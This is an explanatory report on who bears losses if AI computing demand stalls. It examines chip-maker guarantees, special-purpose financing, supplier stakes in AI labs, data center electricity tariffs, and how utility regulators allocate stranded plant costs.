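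Neoclouds such as CoreWeave borrow against their customers' contracts. In July 2025 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. In loans of this type, a subsidiary holds the chips and the customer contract, borrows against both, and uses the customer's payments to service the debt before CoreWeave can take any cash out. Lenders will lend more against a contract with a creditworthy customer than against chips alone. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can seize the chips, and they bear any loss that CoreWeave can't cover. The chips and the contract would probably lose value together, because the most likely reason for a lab to default is a fall in demand for what the chips produce.

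### Chip makers that buy or guarantee capacity

Until April 13, 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, under an order signed in September 2025 (Varghese 2025, Reuters). The order was initially worth $6.3 billion, slightly less than the $6.8 billion reported for CoreWeave's contract with Anthropic. Nvidia's purchases could therefore replace about one customer of that size, and CoreWeave and its lenders would bear any further losses.

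The order also requires CoreWeave to deliver the capacity and meet service requirements. According to Converge Digest, either company can end the agreement on 30 days' notice after a breach, or if the other enters insolvency proceedings and doesn't resolve them within 90 days. Bankruptcy law might stop Nvidia from relying on the insolvency clause, but a failing CoreWeave might still be unable to run its data centers to the required standard. Nvidia's promise is most reliable when CoreWeave has trouble finding customers but is otherwise healthy.

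Nvidia has since made the same kind of promise on a larger scale. By late July 2026 it had agreed to buy $36 billion of computing, typically over six years, from neoclouds that purchase its equipment, according to its quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026). A neocloud can withdraw the capacity at any time and sell it to someone else for more, so Nvidia has to pay when the market is weak. Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of data center leases that it expects to hand over to other companies, and it will owe the rent if nobody takes them.

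Nvidia's largest promise covers a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that it would support the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return, the site will use Nvidia's chips almost exclusively.

Nvidia's support is a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than a set amount. It applies if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay. SB Energy must then try to find a new tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell the site, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia pays roughly the lease's guaranteed minimum value minus whatever SB Energy recovers, according to Nvidia's filing as quoted by Universal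 Asset Owners (2026). Nvidia's payments across all the leases cannot exceed $105 billion.

Dina's title makes the guarantee sound less directly tied to OpenAI's rent than it is. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia says its obligation is limited to defined portions of the lease and power payments. If no new tenant will pay as much rent as OpenAI did, Nvidia covers the difference, up to the guaranteed amount.

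OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for any payout, but Nvidia pays only after OpenAI has defaulted, so it would probably be claiming alongside OpenAI's other unpaid creditors. The State of AI noted that several outlets had cited the reimbursement requirement as a reason for calm. The table works through one building phase with a guaranteed value of $10 billion. Its recovery figures, including 20 cents on the dollar from OpenAI, are assumptions.

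| $ billion | OpenAI fails, demand stays strong | Industry-wide stall |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed value | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Recovered from a new tenant or a sale | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia pays SB Energy | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Nvidia recovers from OpenAI | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia's loss | 0.8 | 5.6 |

Each guarantee generally takes effect only when its lease begins. SB Energy will finish the campus in nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in January 2028. If demand collapsed in 2027, SB Energy's owners and lenders would bear the losses on a half-built campus because no guarantee would yet apply. Once the guarantees take effect, Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. SB Energy and its lenders also bear any loss above the guaranteed amounts, and whoever finances the chips bears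 the risk of losses on them.

### Special-purpose companies

Broadcom has provided a similar backstop for chips instead of buildings. In June 2026, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone launched a platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for AI labs by 2028 (Broadcom, 2026). Its first deal, worth $35 billion, was for Anthropic. The announcement did not explain Broadcom's role, but *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* (Campbell and Pau) describes it as a key financial backstop and a risky way to win orders.

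Cape Fear Advisors pieced together this financing arrangement from several companies' filings. A special-purpose company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom would have to pay if Anthropic's rent and whatever the chips could earn elsewhere no longer covered the guaranteed debt. The lenders bear the risk on the other $6 billion or so.

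The next deal may leave lenders with more of any loss. It would combine about $30 billion of junior debt with $60–70 billion of senior debt, and Broadcom would guarantee only part of the senior debt, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. If Anthropic defaulted at the start, the chips could lose nearly a third of their value before the senior lenders or Broadcom lost anything. Later, that cushion would depend on whether the debt had been repaid faster than the chips lost value. Broadcom also accepts Anthropic's notes as chip rent, so Broadcom could lose money on both the notes and the guarantees if Anthropic went bankrupt.

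Meta's Louisiana campus, Hyperion, uses a special-purpose structure in which Meta will be both the AI lab and the tenant. Blue Owl, a private-credit firm, owns 80% of the $27 billion project and Meta owns 20%, according to Fortune (2025). Meta's leases initially run for only four years, with options to extend. Few lenders would fund a campus that large on four years of rent, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth too little, Meta must make a cash payment, subject to a cap and certain conditions.

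Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders and that the arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's books. S&P Global Ratings gave the bonds an A+ rating. Blue Owl's investors and the bondholders, including PIMCO and BlackRock, bear any loss beyond the cap and the risk after year 16. If the campus opens in about 2029, the guarantee will end roughly four years before the bonds mature in 2049.

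The shorter lease gives Meta a choice that Oracle lacks. Meta can leave after four years and pay the capped shortfall, or stay and pay rent. Leaving would cost it little in a strong market, because the campus would hold its value.

### Suppliers that own part of the lab

Several suppliers have also bought shares in the labs that owe them money. Morningstar's *Ahead of IPOs, AI giants keep making circular deals* lists stakes of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. Microsoft and Nvidia together committed $15 billion to Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

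A supplier that also owns shares in the lab can lose twice. A cloud company that recovers 30% of a $14 billion damages claim loses $9.8 billion. If it also holds $20 billion of the lab's shares, it would probably lose all of that, because creditors are paid before shareholders. The total loss would then be $29.8 billion, about three times the loss on the contract alone. Part of the loss on the shares may only reverse an earlier paper gain, but it would still reduce reported profits, and the supplier could no longer sell the shares to cover the unpaid bills.

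Those paper gains are already large. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon added $12.3 billion to the value of its private investments in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of its Anthropic stake. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on shares in the first half of its fiscal year, 17% of its pre-tax income, though its holdings go well beyond AI labs. A stall could turn those gains into losses just as the companies' sales fell.

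Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, argued in the Morningstar article that cloud companies are better protected than this. Microsoft takes 20% of OpenAI's revenue and is owed years of cloud payments, so when OpenAI's revenue disappoints, he said, "they get paid first." That is true while the lab can pay its bills, so a mild slump would mainly hurt the lab's other shareholders. In a bankruptcy, Microsoft would have to wait with the other creditors for most of what it was owed, and its shares would rank behind all the creditors' claims.

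### Would strong companies absorb the loss?

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft earn enough to cover very large losses. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026 (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). At that rate, it would earn the $105 billion maximum on the Ohio guarantees in less than five months, and that maximum would never fall due all at once. Hyperscalers can also use idle chips in their own services, which a special-purpose company cannot. If one lab failed while demand for computing stayed strong, these companies would probably absorb most of the loss on their own contracts without serious trouble.

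Chip makers would be less able to pay in a general stall, because their profits depend on the same demand. Data centers supplied 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. In July, Nvidia had $56.6 billion of cash and debt securities. It had also committed to buy $279 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, mostly by January 2029, though it can cancel or reschedule some of that. In a stall, it would have to pay its suppliers and pay for the neoclouds' unsold capacity while its own sales fell.

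Guarantees also tend to go to the borrowers most likely to need them. Nvidia said in its July filing that neoclouds and AI labs can't obtain enough long-term contracts and investment-grade financing on their own, while it expects large cloud companies to arrange their own sites. The Ohio guarantee's early-exit clause implies that OpenAI doesn't yet have a credit rating that satisfies Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has warned that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue doesn't grow faster, but OpenAI disputed the report.

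The credit evidence from 2026 suggests that analysts and investors were worried about particular borrowers and guarantees, but did not expect widespread default. Moody's July warning covered only six companies, including Oracle and CoreWeave. S&P expected Broadcom's backstop to have only a "modestly negative impact" on its credit, but called it a debt-like obligation, according to Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*. Similar deals could eventually cover $700 billion of chip purchases, though Broadcom would guarantee only part of that. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% one day in July on reports that its Ohio guarantee might reach $250 billion (Fortune, 2026). It finally agreed to less than half that amount.

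Some of these obligations don't yet appear on company balance sheets. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's had counted $662 billion of future data center leases that five hyperscalers had signed but not yet recorded there. An investor who looks only at reported debt will underestimate how much rent these companies would still owe if scaling stalled.

Private lenders will probably carry more of the risk as the buildout grows. In August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large capital providers to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The providers would choose and fund the projects, and Nvidia could guarantee part of the value of particular projects. If a lab failed and stopped paying rent, any loss that Nvidia's guarantees didn't cover would fall on the funds that lent the money and on the insurers and pension savers invested in them.

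## Read the electricity terms: what a data center owes for power it does not draw

An idle data center still gets a power bill, which usually goes to the cloud company or the site's developer, not the AI lab. A utility charges a large customer for energy (the amount of electricity it uses) and for demand (the highest rate at which it draws power, in kilowatts). When the chips stop, the energy charge falls almost to nothing, but the utility relies on the demand charge to pay for the lines, and perhaps a power plant, that it has already built.

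A data center's electricity terms are in either a special contract, negotiated for one customer, or a large-load tariff, a published set of terms for every very large customer of a utility. Three tariffs show how much the terms vary. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio set the terms for AEP Ohio, which serves the fast-growing data center cluster around Columbus, in a July 2025 order that Walmart (2025) attached to a filing in a Florida rate case. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) sets out GS-5, Dominion Energy's tariff for large users in Virginia, which takes effect in January 2027. *Beyond the Headlines*, by Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) at the energy consultancy E3, summarises the tariff that Indiana Michigan Power, a sister company of AEP Ohio, filed with its state commission in February 2025.

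### Who has to sign, and for how long

These tariffs apply only to customers above a size threshold. AEP Ohio's covers new data centers above 25 megawatts, and it counts the sites of affiliated companies together, so a developer can't avoid the tariff by splitting a campus into small accounts. Data center companies argued that the tariff unlawfully discriminates against them, since a steel mill of the same size is exempt. The Ohio commission disagreed, partly because data centers carry risks that affect the whole industry at once, and it later rejected the same arguments again, as News From The States reported. Indiana Michigan Power's tariff applies to any customer with at least 70 megawatts at one site or 150 megawatts across several. Dominion's applies from 25 megawatts if the customer's average use is at least 75% of its peak, which is true of most data centers but not of most other businesses.

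Secondary accounts differ on the length of the contract. Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff* says customers must pay for 85% of their subscribed electricity for up to 12 years, while the law firm Vorys gives a minimum of eight years. Both figures come from the same clause. Because a new data center fills up gradually, the contract opens with a ramp-up period of at most four years, then runs for eight more at the full commitment. During the ramp-up the customer commits to less, starting at 50% of its reserved capacity in the first year and reaching 90% in the fourth.

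Dominion's 14-year term includes the ramp-up, which can also take four years, so the full commitment may last only ten. Indiana Michigan Power's 12-year term begins after the ramp-up, which gives it the longest full commitment of the three, even though Dominion's stated term is longer.

Some proposals set longer terms. Kentucky Power asked for 20 years and five years' notice of termination, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission. A Maryland bill that died in committee would have required 20 years after the ramp-up. Even these terms are shorter than the life of a power line. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* reports that an advocacy group estimated individual ratepayers would bear 61% of certain grid upgrade costs after GS-5's 14 years run out.

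### The minimum bill

The minimum demand charge decides what the customer owes for power it doesn't draw. In its usual form:

Monthly demand bill = charge per kilowatt × the greater of (a × reserved capacity) and (b × highest past peak)

Here a and b are shares set by the tariff. If the customer's actual demand exceeds both amounts, it pays for its actual demand. The second term stops a customer from running at full load for a few months and then paying as if it never had.

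| | AEP Ohio | Indiana Michigan Power | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take it | New data centers over 25 MW | Customers of 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW in total | Customers of 25 MW or more with steady use |
| Years at full commitment | 8 | 12 | 10 or more |
| Minimum share of reserved capacity | Up to 85% | 80% | 85% for lines, 60% for generation |
| Billed demand if a customer reserves 100 MW and never draws more than 30 MW | 82.5 MW | 80 MW | 85 MW for lines, 60 MW for generation |

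AEP Ohio's minimum is almost always quoted as 85%, which is the maximum under the sliding scale the commission approved. Above 75 megawatts, a customer pays for at least 57.5 megawatts plus every megawatt over 75, capped at 85% of the total. A 100-megawatt customer therefore pays for at least 82.5 megawatts, and the cap applies only above about 117 megawatts. If the 100-megawatt customer had hit 100 megawatts in any of the past 11 months, the past-peak rule would raise that minimum to 85 megawatts.

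Suppose AEP Ohio charges $10 a kilowatt each month, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. A customer that reserved 100 megawatts and draws 30 pays:

82,500 kilowatts × $10 = $825,000 a month

Without a minimum, the customer would pay $300,000, so it owes $525,000 a month for power it does not draw. Under the utility's older tariff, which Vorys says had a 65% minimum, the bill would have been $650,000. The customer also pays for the energy it uses.

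The three minimums don't give the same protection. AEP Ohio doesn't own the power plants that serve its customers, so its charge covers only lines and related equipment. Indiana Michigan Power and Dominion supply power as well as deliver it. Dominion's minimum for generation is lower, at 60%, so it leaves more of the cost of an unused plant uncovered. It also excludes what Dominion spends on capacity in the regional market.

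These sums are small for the company that signs. At the same assumed price, a one-gigawatt site in Ohio would owe a minimum of about $102 million a year, a little over 1% of the $8.5 billion yearly cost in Epoch AI's model. Even a charge three times higher would be small for a solvent cloud company compared with the cost of its chips. So a minimum demand charge will seldom stop such a company from building, and a cautious one may still reserve more power than it expects to need. The charge matters far more to the utility, which has no chip business to absorb the loss.

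### Equipment, collateral and the way out

Before a data center can draw any power, the utility must build a line and usually a substation for it. Many utilities ask the customer to pay for this local equipment upfront, through what is called a contribution in aid of construction. Whatever the customer pays in advance can't become a stranded cost for anyone else. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), a policy paper hosted by Vanderbilt University, recommends that large customers always cover the local costs they cause. Under AEP Ohio's order, a customer that cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, must reimburse the whole cost of construction. This obligation ends when the project is complete, and the minimum charge then applies. Neither arrangement normally pays for the big regional lines, which were the main reason AEP Ohio wanted a tariff.

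Utilities can require collateral, such as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee, in case a customer stops paying its minimum charges. AEP Ohio requires collateral equal to half of the customer's minimum charges over the contract, unless the customer has strong credit ratings. Dominion requires $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt site, but cuts this by up to 70% for customers with good credit and releases a fourteenth of it each year. If the collateral is a letter of credit, the bank pays the utility and must then try to recover the money from the failed customer, so part of the loss moves to the bank.

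Leaving early is expensive in both Virginia and Ohio. A Dominion customer that closes must pay all the minimum charges left in its contract. An AEP Ohio customer can leave after five years at full commitment by paying three more years of minimum charges, so it pays for eight years, the same as if it had stayed. The Ohio order returns this money to AEP Ohio's other customers and gives the utility six months to propose how. The Virginia commission left the question of who should receive the money for later cases.

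Utilities differ in how far they let a customer shrink its reservation. Dominion lets it give up 20% of its reserved capacity at no cost, and another 30% if a different customer takes that capacity over. Each reduction requires 36 months' notice. For a 100-megawatt site, the free reduction would lower the minimum billed for lines from 85 megawatts to 68 after three years. AEP Ohio allows no free reduction, but a customer can pass up to 25% of its capacity to another data center, provided the move strands no equipment and no money changes hands beyond the costs of the transfer. Several data center companies wanted 50%, but the commission refused, partly because it feared an illegal resale market in capacity.

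The right to transfer power capacity would be worth little in a stall, like a lab's right to resell computing. The free 20% would keep its value because it doesn't depend on anyone else. CoBank, a lender, says such clauses can matter as much as the rate because they determine who bears the risk when a project shrinks or leaves.

### Fewer speculative requests

Large-load tariffs have spread quickly. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026) counted 77 tariffs and service rules at 60 utilities on March 31, 2026, up from a little over 65 a few months earlier, according to Canary Media. Regulators had approved 51 of the 77. Energy Central's *Large load tariffs proliferate as states take more active role* reports that regulators approved 29 in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, and that the list now covers 36 states.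 E3 cites a smaller count, 25 utilities in 19 states, which includes only tariffs specifically for data centers.

Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, found that tariffs and similar measures were still gaining ground in the autumn, though public hostility to data centers, shifting state policies and the way utilities earn their profits were complicating these efforts. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) calls the new tariffs the strongest tool now available to protect utilities and ratepayers from projects that fail. That judgment is based on the tariffs' terms, since most are too new for a large default to have tested them.

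The best evidence of an effect so far comes from requests for power at AEP Ohio. In March 2023 the utility stopped signing new data center customers in central Ohio and let them join a queue instead. More than 50 did, asking for about 30 gigawatts in an area whose existing peak was around 4. They hadn't signed anything, and AEP Ohio conceded that much of this demand might never appear. After the tariff took effect, the utility cut its large-load forecast from 30 gigawatts to 13, according to Utility Dive.

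The drop is large, but it's hard to say which term caused it. The new rules also require a developer to show that it controls the land, pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study and sign within 60 days. Those steps alone would remove a developer who had asked several utilities to supply one project. The weakest applicants have left the queue, but we still don't know whether the remaining ones will pay for 8 years if demand for computing falls. Thirteen gigawatts is still about three times central Ohio's recent peak, and manufacturers in the state say the figure remains inflated.

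The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) objects that the commission produced no analysis showing that the minimums protect anyone. It cites the association's own expert, who testified that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs for customers. The association opposed the tariff throughout, but it is right that a minimum payment also helps the utility, which told investors that contractual minimums were raising its revenue.

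### A load that never arrives

Bertolacini and colleagues estimated for E3 what the full set of protections is worth by modelling a 100-megawatt data center in Virginia that signs under GS-5 and never opens. They assumed that Dominion had no spare capacity and had to build for the data center, at a cost of $415 million in 2025 dollars. They also assumed that Dominion would recover nothing under the older tariff. Under GS-5 it would collect an exit fee worth $215 million, equal to 14 years of minimum demand charges paid at once, and $142 million of collateral. That would leave a net cost of $57 million, a reduction of 86%.

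The estimate has been influential, but it needs some care because CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. CloudHQ had also been a party to the Virginia case that created GS-5. E3 states that the conclusions are its own, and it has released its spreadsheet model so readers can change the assumptions.

One assumption does most of the work. E3 adds the collateral to the exit fee, as though Dominion would keep both. Collateral normally secures a debt, and the Virginia order provides for Dominion to return cash collateral to the customer. A customer that paid its exit fee in full would presumably get its collateral back. A customer that went bankrupt would pay little or none of the fee, and Dominion would keep the collateral. Using E3's own figures, the cases come out very differently:

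| What Dominion collects | Recovered, $ million | Net cost, $ million | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit fee and collateral, as E3 assumes | 357 | 57 | 86% |
| Exit fee only | 215 | 200 | 52% |
| Full collateral only | 142 | 273 | 34% |
| Collateral after the 70% credit discount only | 43 | 372 | 10% |

The last two rows exclude anything Dominion might later recover as an unsecured creditor. They still suggest that 86% is close to a best case, and that a reduction of about half is more plausible when the customer can pay.

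Other assumptions have the opposite effect. E3 gives the unused plants and lines no resale value, although Dominion could probably find another customer or sell the capacity in the regional market unless the whole industry had stalled. E3 also assumes that Dominion buys 60% of the site's power from the regional market, which it can stop doing. A utility that built its own plants for the whole load could lose more, and E3 notes that the risk of stranded equipment is greater at campuses of a gigawatt or more.

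### Where the protection is thin

A high minimum does little if the rate is too low. If the rate covers only 70% of what the lines cost, an 85% minimum recovers about 60%. This is a concern in Virginia, where Dominion earned a return of 6.28% in 2024 from the customers who will move to GS-5, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting, and only 3.01% on transmission. It earned more than 20% on both measures from the large customers staying in the old class. The Virginia State Corporation Commission ordered Dominion to develop other ways of dividing these costs, but most of that work is not yet done. The rate matters even when a data center opens on schedule and pays every bill. In E3's model, such a data center leaves the system $37 million better off in the central case, but $92 million worse off if the power to serve it is expensive.

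It also matters which company signed the contract. Meta's contract in New Mexico was signed by a subsidiary, Greater Kudu LLC, and Oracle's in Saline Township by Green Chile Ventures. Unless the parent company has guaranteed the contract, the utility can claim only the collateral and whatever the subsidiary owns, much like lenders to a special-purpose company. Ohio's commission dealt with part of the problem by letting a financial sponsor provide the collateral only if it also co-signs the contract.

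A company with an excellent credit rating may post almost no collateral under a contract that lasts more than a decade, and its rating can fall a long way in that time. Opponents of collateral cited AEP Ohio's statement to its regulators that it knew of no customer above 25 megawatts that had gone bankrupt in the past ten years. But AI demand didn't fall in those years, and most of the load AEP Ohio was planning for didn't yet exist. Dominion's collateral also shrinks on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to the customer's finances. A 100-megawatt customer with the full credit discount starts with $45 million and has $22.5 million left halfway through.

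Special contracts are harder to judge because outsiders often can't see the terms that matter, such as the collateral in Saline Township. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* recommends that public tariffs govern every rate and term for large customers. Tariffs don't guarantee openness, though. In Ohio, the data center companies' rival proposal would have required AEP Ohio to post its standard contracts online, but the version the commission adopted doesn't require this. Virginia's commission hasn't decided whether Dominion's reports on customers' capacity reductions will be confidential.

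The largest gap in the rules may be that they don't cover customers who signed early. When AEP Ohio asked for its tariff, it already had contracts for 4,400 megawatts of new load by 2030, about 4,000 of it from data centers. Those customers keep their old terms and can each add up to 25 megawatts without losing them. The 4,000 megawatts are more likely to be built than anything in the queue, so the new rules don't cover a good part of the load that could strand equipment in the next few years. Dominion's minimum charges don't apply to customers it served before 2016, and its 14-year contract and collateral rules apply only to customers who sign and first take service from January 2027. A developer who expects trouble therefore has a strong reason to sign before then.

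## Work out what the utility can charge its other customers

Minimum charges, exit fees and collateral cover part of what a departing data center leaves unpaid. The utility bears the rest at first, but it can ask its state regulator to let it charge its other customers. What they pay depends on how the regulator sets electricity prices and what it decides about an unneeded plant.

### The cost-of-service formula

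A regulated utility has a local monopoly, so a state commission sets its prices, in a proceeding called a rate case that usually happens every few years. The commission first works out how much the utility may collect in a year:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include fuel and taxes. The rate base is what the utility has invested in plants and lines, minus the depreciation customers have already paid. The allowed return covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. In June 2026 Indiana's commission raised AES Indiana's rates by $71 million and allowed the utility, which serves the Indianapolis area, a 9.5% return on the shareholders' part of its investment, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Indiana governor calls for rehearing of AES rate case* (2026).

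The commission then divides the total among classes of customers. According to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the utility usually sorts its costs into generation, transmission, distribution and customer service, and works out whether energy use, peak demand or the number of customers drives each cost. Each class pays according to its share of that driver.

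In states where the utility owns power plants, such as Indiana and Virginia, a plant built for a data center can end up in the rate base. In Ohio, investors in independent power companies carry more of the risk that such a plant goes unused.

### What one departure does to everyone else's bill

Suppose a utility's existing system costs $560 million a year. The utility builds a $1 billion gas plant for a data center, depreciates it evenly over 25 years and earns an 8% return on it. The data center pays all of the plant's fixed costs plus $20 million a year toward the existing system, so the other customers pay $540 million a year.

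After five years the data center closes. Customers have paid off $200 million of the plant, so $800 million remains in the rate base. In the sixth year the plant costs $40 million in depreciation and $64 million in return. If the commission lets the utility recover both in full, the other customers owe $560 million + $104 million = $664 million, or 23% more than before. A household that paid $100 a month would pay $123 if bills rose by the same percentage for every customer class.

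The $104 million is the stranded cost. The other $20 million only returns customers to what they would have paid without the data center.

The utility's shareholders absorb the shortfall until the next rate case, when prices can change. Any exit fee that the commission credits to customers reduces the price increase that follows. But if customers respond to higher prices by using less power, the utility has to spread the same fixed costs over fewer sales, and prices rise again.

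### The tests for an unused plant

The commission doesn't have to allow the $104 million. It can ask whether the utility's decision was prudent, meaning a sensible utility would have made the same choice with the information available at the time. A wrong forecast doesn't prove imprudence. In a 1923 US Supreme Court case about Southwestern Bell, Justice Louis Brandeis argued that regulators should assume an investment was reasonable unless someone shows otherwise, and many commissions still start with that assumption. If the commission finds the decision imprudent, the utility's shareholders pay. For a plant built for a data center, the best evidence would be whether the customer had signed a contract and posted collateral before the utility committed its own money.

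Even if a plant was prudent to build, it may fail the used-and-useful test, under which customers pay only for equipment that serves them. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania keep the cost of canceled nuclear plants out of customers' bills, even though the utilities had acted prudently, because their overall return was still reasonable. Some states apply the test much more strictly than others. A finished gas plant would often pass at least in part, since it can serve other customers or replace an older plant.

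Different rules may apply if the utility abandons a project before finishing it. In 1985 Indiana's Supreme Court barred a utility, Northern Indiana Public Service Company, from charging customers for a canceled plant that had never served them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, has let utilities recover more. In a 1988 decision about New England Power, it adopted a policy of letting utilities recover half of their prudent investment in an abandoned project. Its Order No. 679 (2006) allows full recovery for some transmission projects that fail for reasons outside the utility's control. A data center's withdrawal would probably count as such a reason.

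Regulators can also let a utility recover the cost over several years without a return, so shareholders get their money back but earn nothing on it in the meantime. Some states also let the utility sell bonds that customers repay through a charge they can't avoid. Because the charge is so secure, the bonds carry a lower interest rate than the utility's allowed return. Indiana passed such a law in 2021, and the utility CenterPoint used it in 2023 for a retired coal plant.

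The table applies these decisions to the $800 million balance, with 20 years left. It assumes bonds at 5% and no resale of the plant. The last column is discounted to today's money at 8%.

| $ million | Customers pay in first year | Customers pay over 20 years | Shareholders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery with a return | 104 | 1,472 | 0 |
| Refinancing with customer-backed bonds | 64 | 1,284 | 0 |
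| Full recovery without a return | 40 | 800 | 407 |
| Half recovered, with a return | 52 | 736 | 400 |
| Nothing recovered | 0 | 0 | 800 |

Refinancing helps customers, but they still pay for a plant they don't need. Shareholders get their $800 million back at once and give up only the future profit on it.

### AEP's surplus capacity

American Electric Power (AEP), the parent of AEP Ohio, has already faced a small version of this problem. Four of its other utilities, which serve parts of Indiana, Kentucky, Virginia, West Virginia and other states, had more generating capacity than they needed for the year starting in June 2026. They had already sold 1,237.3 megawatts of it through PJM, the operator of a 13-state power grid, and PJM's rules capped such sales at 1,300 megawatts. In November 2025 they asked FERC for permission to sell up to 750 megawatts more, according to a PJM filing (2025).

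Jaffe (2025), in *Utilities adopt large load tariffs*, reported as fact that the utilities had acquired the 750 megawatts for data centers that never materialized. That account came from two opponents of AEP, PJM's independent market monitor and a trade group of power producers, which told FERC only that this appeared to be what had happened, according to Utility Dive. PJM supported the sale because supplies looked tight. FERC refused to allow it in February 2026. By then PJM had capacity to spare, and FERC said AEP had a surplus "because of its own business decisions".

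At the $329.17 per megawatt-day that PJM's main auction had paid, the 750 megawatts would have earned:

750 × $329.17 × 365 = $90 million

The actual sale would probably have earned less, because PJM wasn't looking to buy more capacity in AEP's zone.

FERC's decision didn't settle who pays for the surplus. The market monitor said the utilities' customers fully guarantee the cost of the plants. But state commissions set those customers' rates, and a consumer advocate could cite FERC's remark to argue that the purchase was imprudent. Customers benefit when a utility sells its surplus. Indiana Michigan Power, one of the four utilities, cut a monthly charge partly because it expected more revenue from selling excess power in 2026, according to MNC Nation's *I&M Power says lower electric bills are likely*.

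A surplus can also disappear quickly. By November 2026 another of the four, Kentucky Power, had agreed to buy capacity from two 71-year-old coal plants to back up a data center (Tate, 2026, *A Kentucky data center's backstop to meet energy needs?*). The agreement lasts only two years, so if the data center doesn't come, the unneeded capacity will cost far less than a new plant would.

### AES Indiana and Google

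On October 7, 2026, Indiana's commission approved a $737 million AES Indiana project to supply a Google data center in Monrovia. AES Indiana says the contract runs for at least 15 years and that Google will pay for all of its power and all the new infrastructure it requires. Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, fears that other customers could still pay for $74 million of transmission upgrades (Cassel, 2026, *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*).

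Both sides could be partly right, because they may be counting different equipment. An expert told Paullin (2026), in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, that a local substation is fairly easy to trace to one data center, but regional upgrades also benefit other users and can cross state lines.

AES Indiana estimated that, over the contract, Google would contribute about $300 million to its fixed costs at minimum demand and more than $770 million at forecast demand, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. If AI demand stalled and Google used only the minimum, other customers would lose more than 60% of the expected benefit. They would still benefit if the estimate is right, and Google is among the customers least likely to default. What happens after year 15 is more uncertain. The project includes solar farms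 and batteries, and solar farms often run for 30 years. If Google's payments cover only 15 years' worth of their cost, other customers will have to pay the rest.

The project has also led the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) to reopen AES Indiana's June rate increase. In September, the commission agreed to take more evidence on how the data center affects rates. Citizens Action Coalition says that during the rate case AES Indiana played down the chance of a large data center, according to Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026). If a commission sets rates without counting a large customer that later arrives, other customers pay too much of the fixed costs until the commission resets the rates. Cassel (2026) reported in *Customers could pay higher AES rate before state could possibly reverse it* that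 customers may pay the higher rate before the review ends.

### Power plants for a single customer

Other customers are more exposed when a utility builds large plants mainly for one data center. In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved three gas plants, costing about $3.2 billion, that Entergy Louisiana proposed mainly to serve Meta's Hyperion campus. Meta's power contract runs for 15 years, and the plants should last at least 30. If Meta paid one-thirtieth of the cost each year, $1.6 billion would remain unpaid when the contract ended. With level payments over 30 years at 7% interest, about $2.3 billion would remain.

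If the area needed the power by then, other customers would get plants with half their life left, perhaps at a good price. If the area didn't need it, the tests above would probably favor Entergy. The commission approved the plants in advance, which makes it hard to call them imprudent later, and after 15 years of service it would be hard to argue that they had never been useful.

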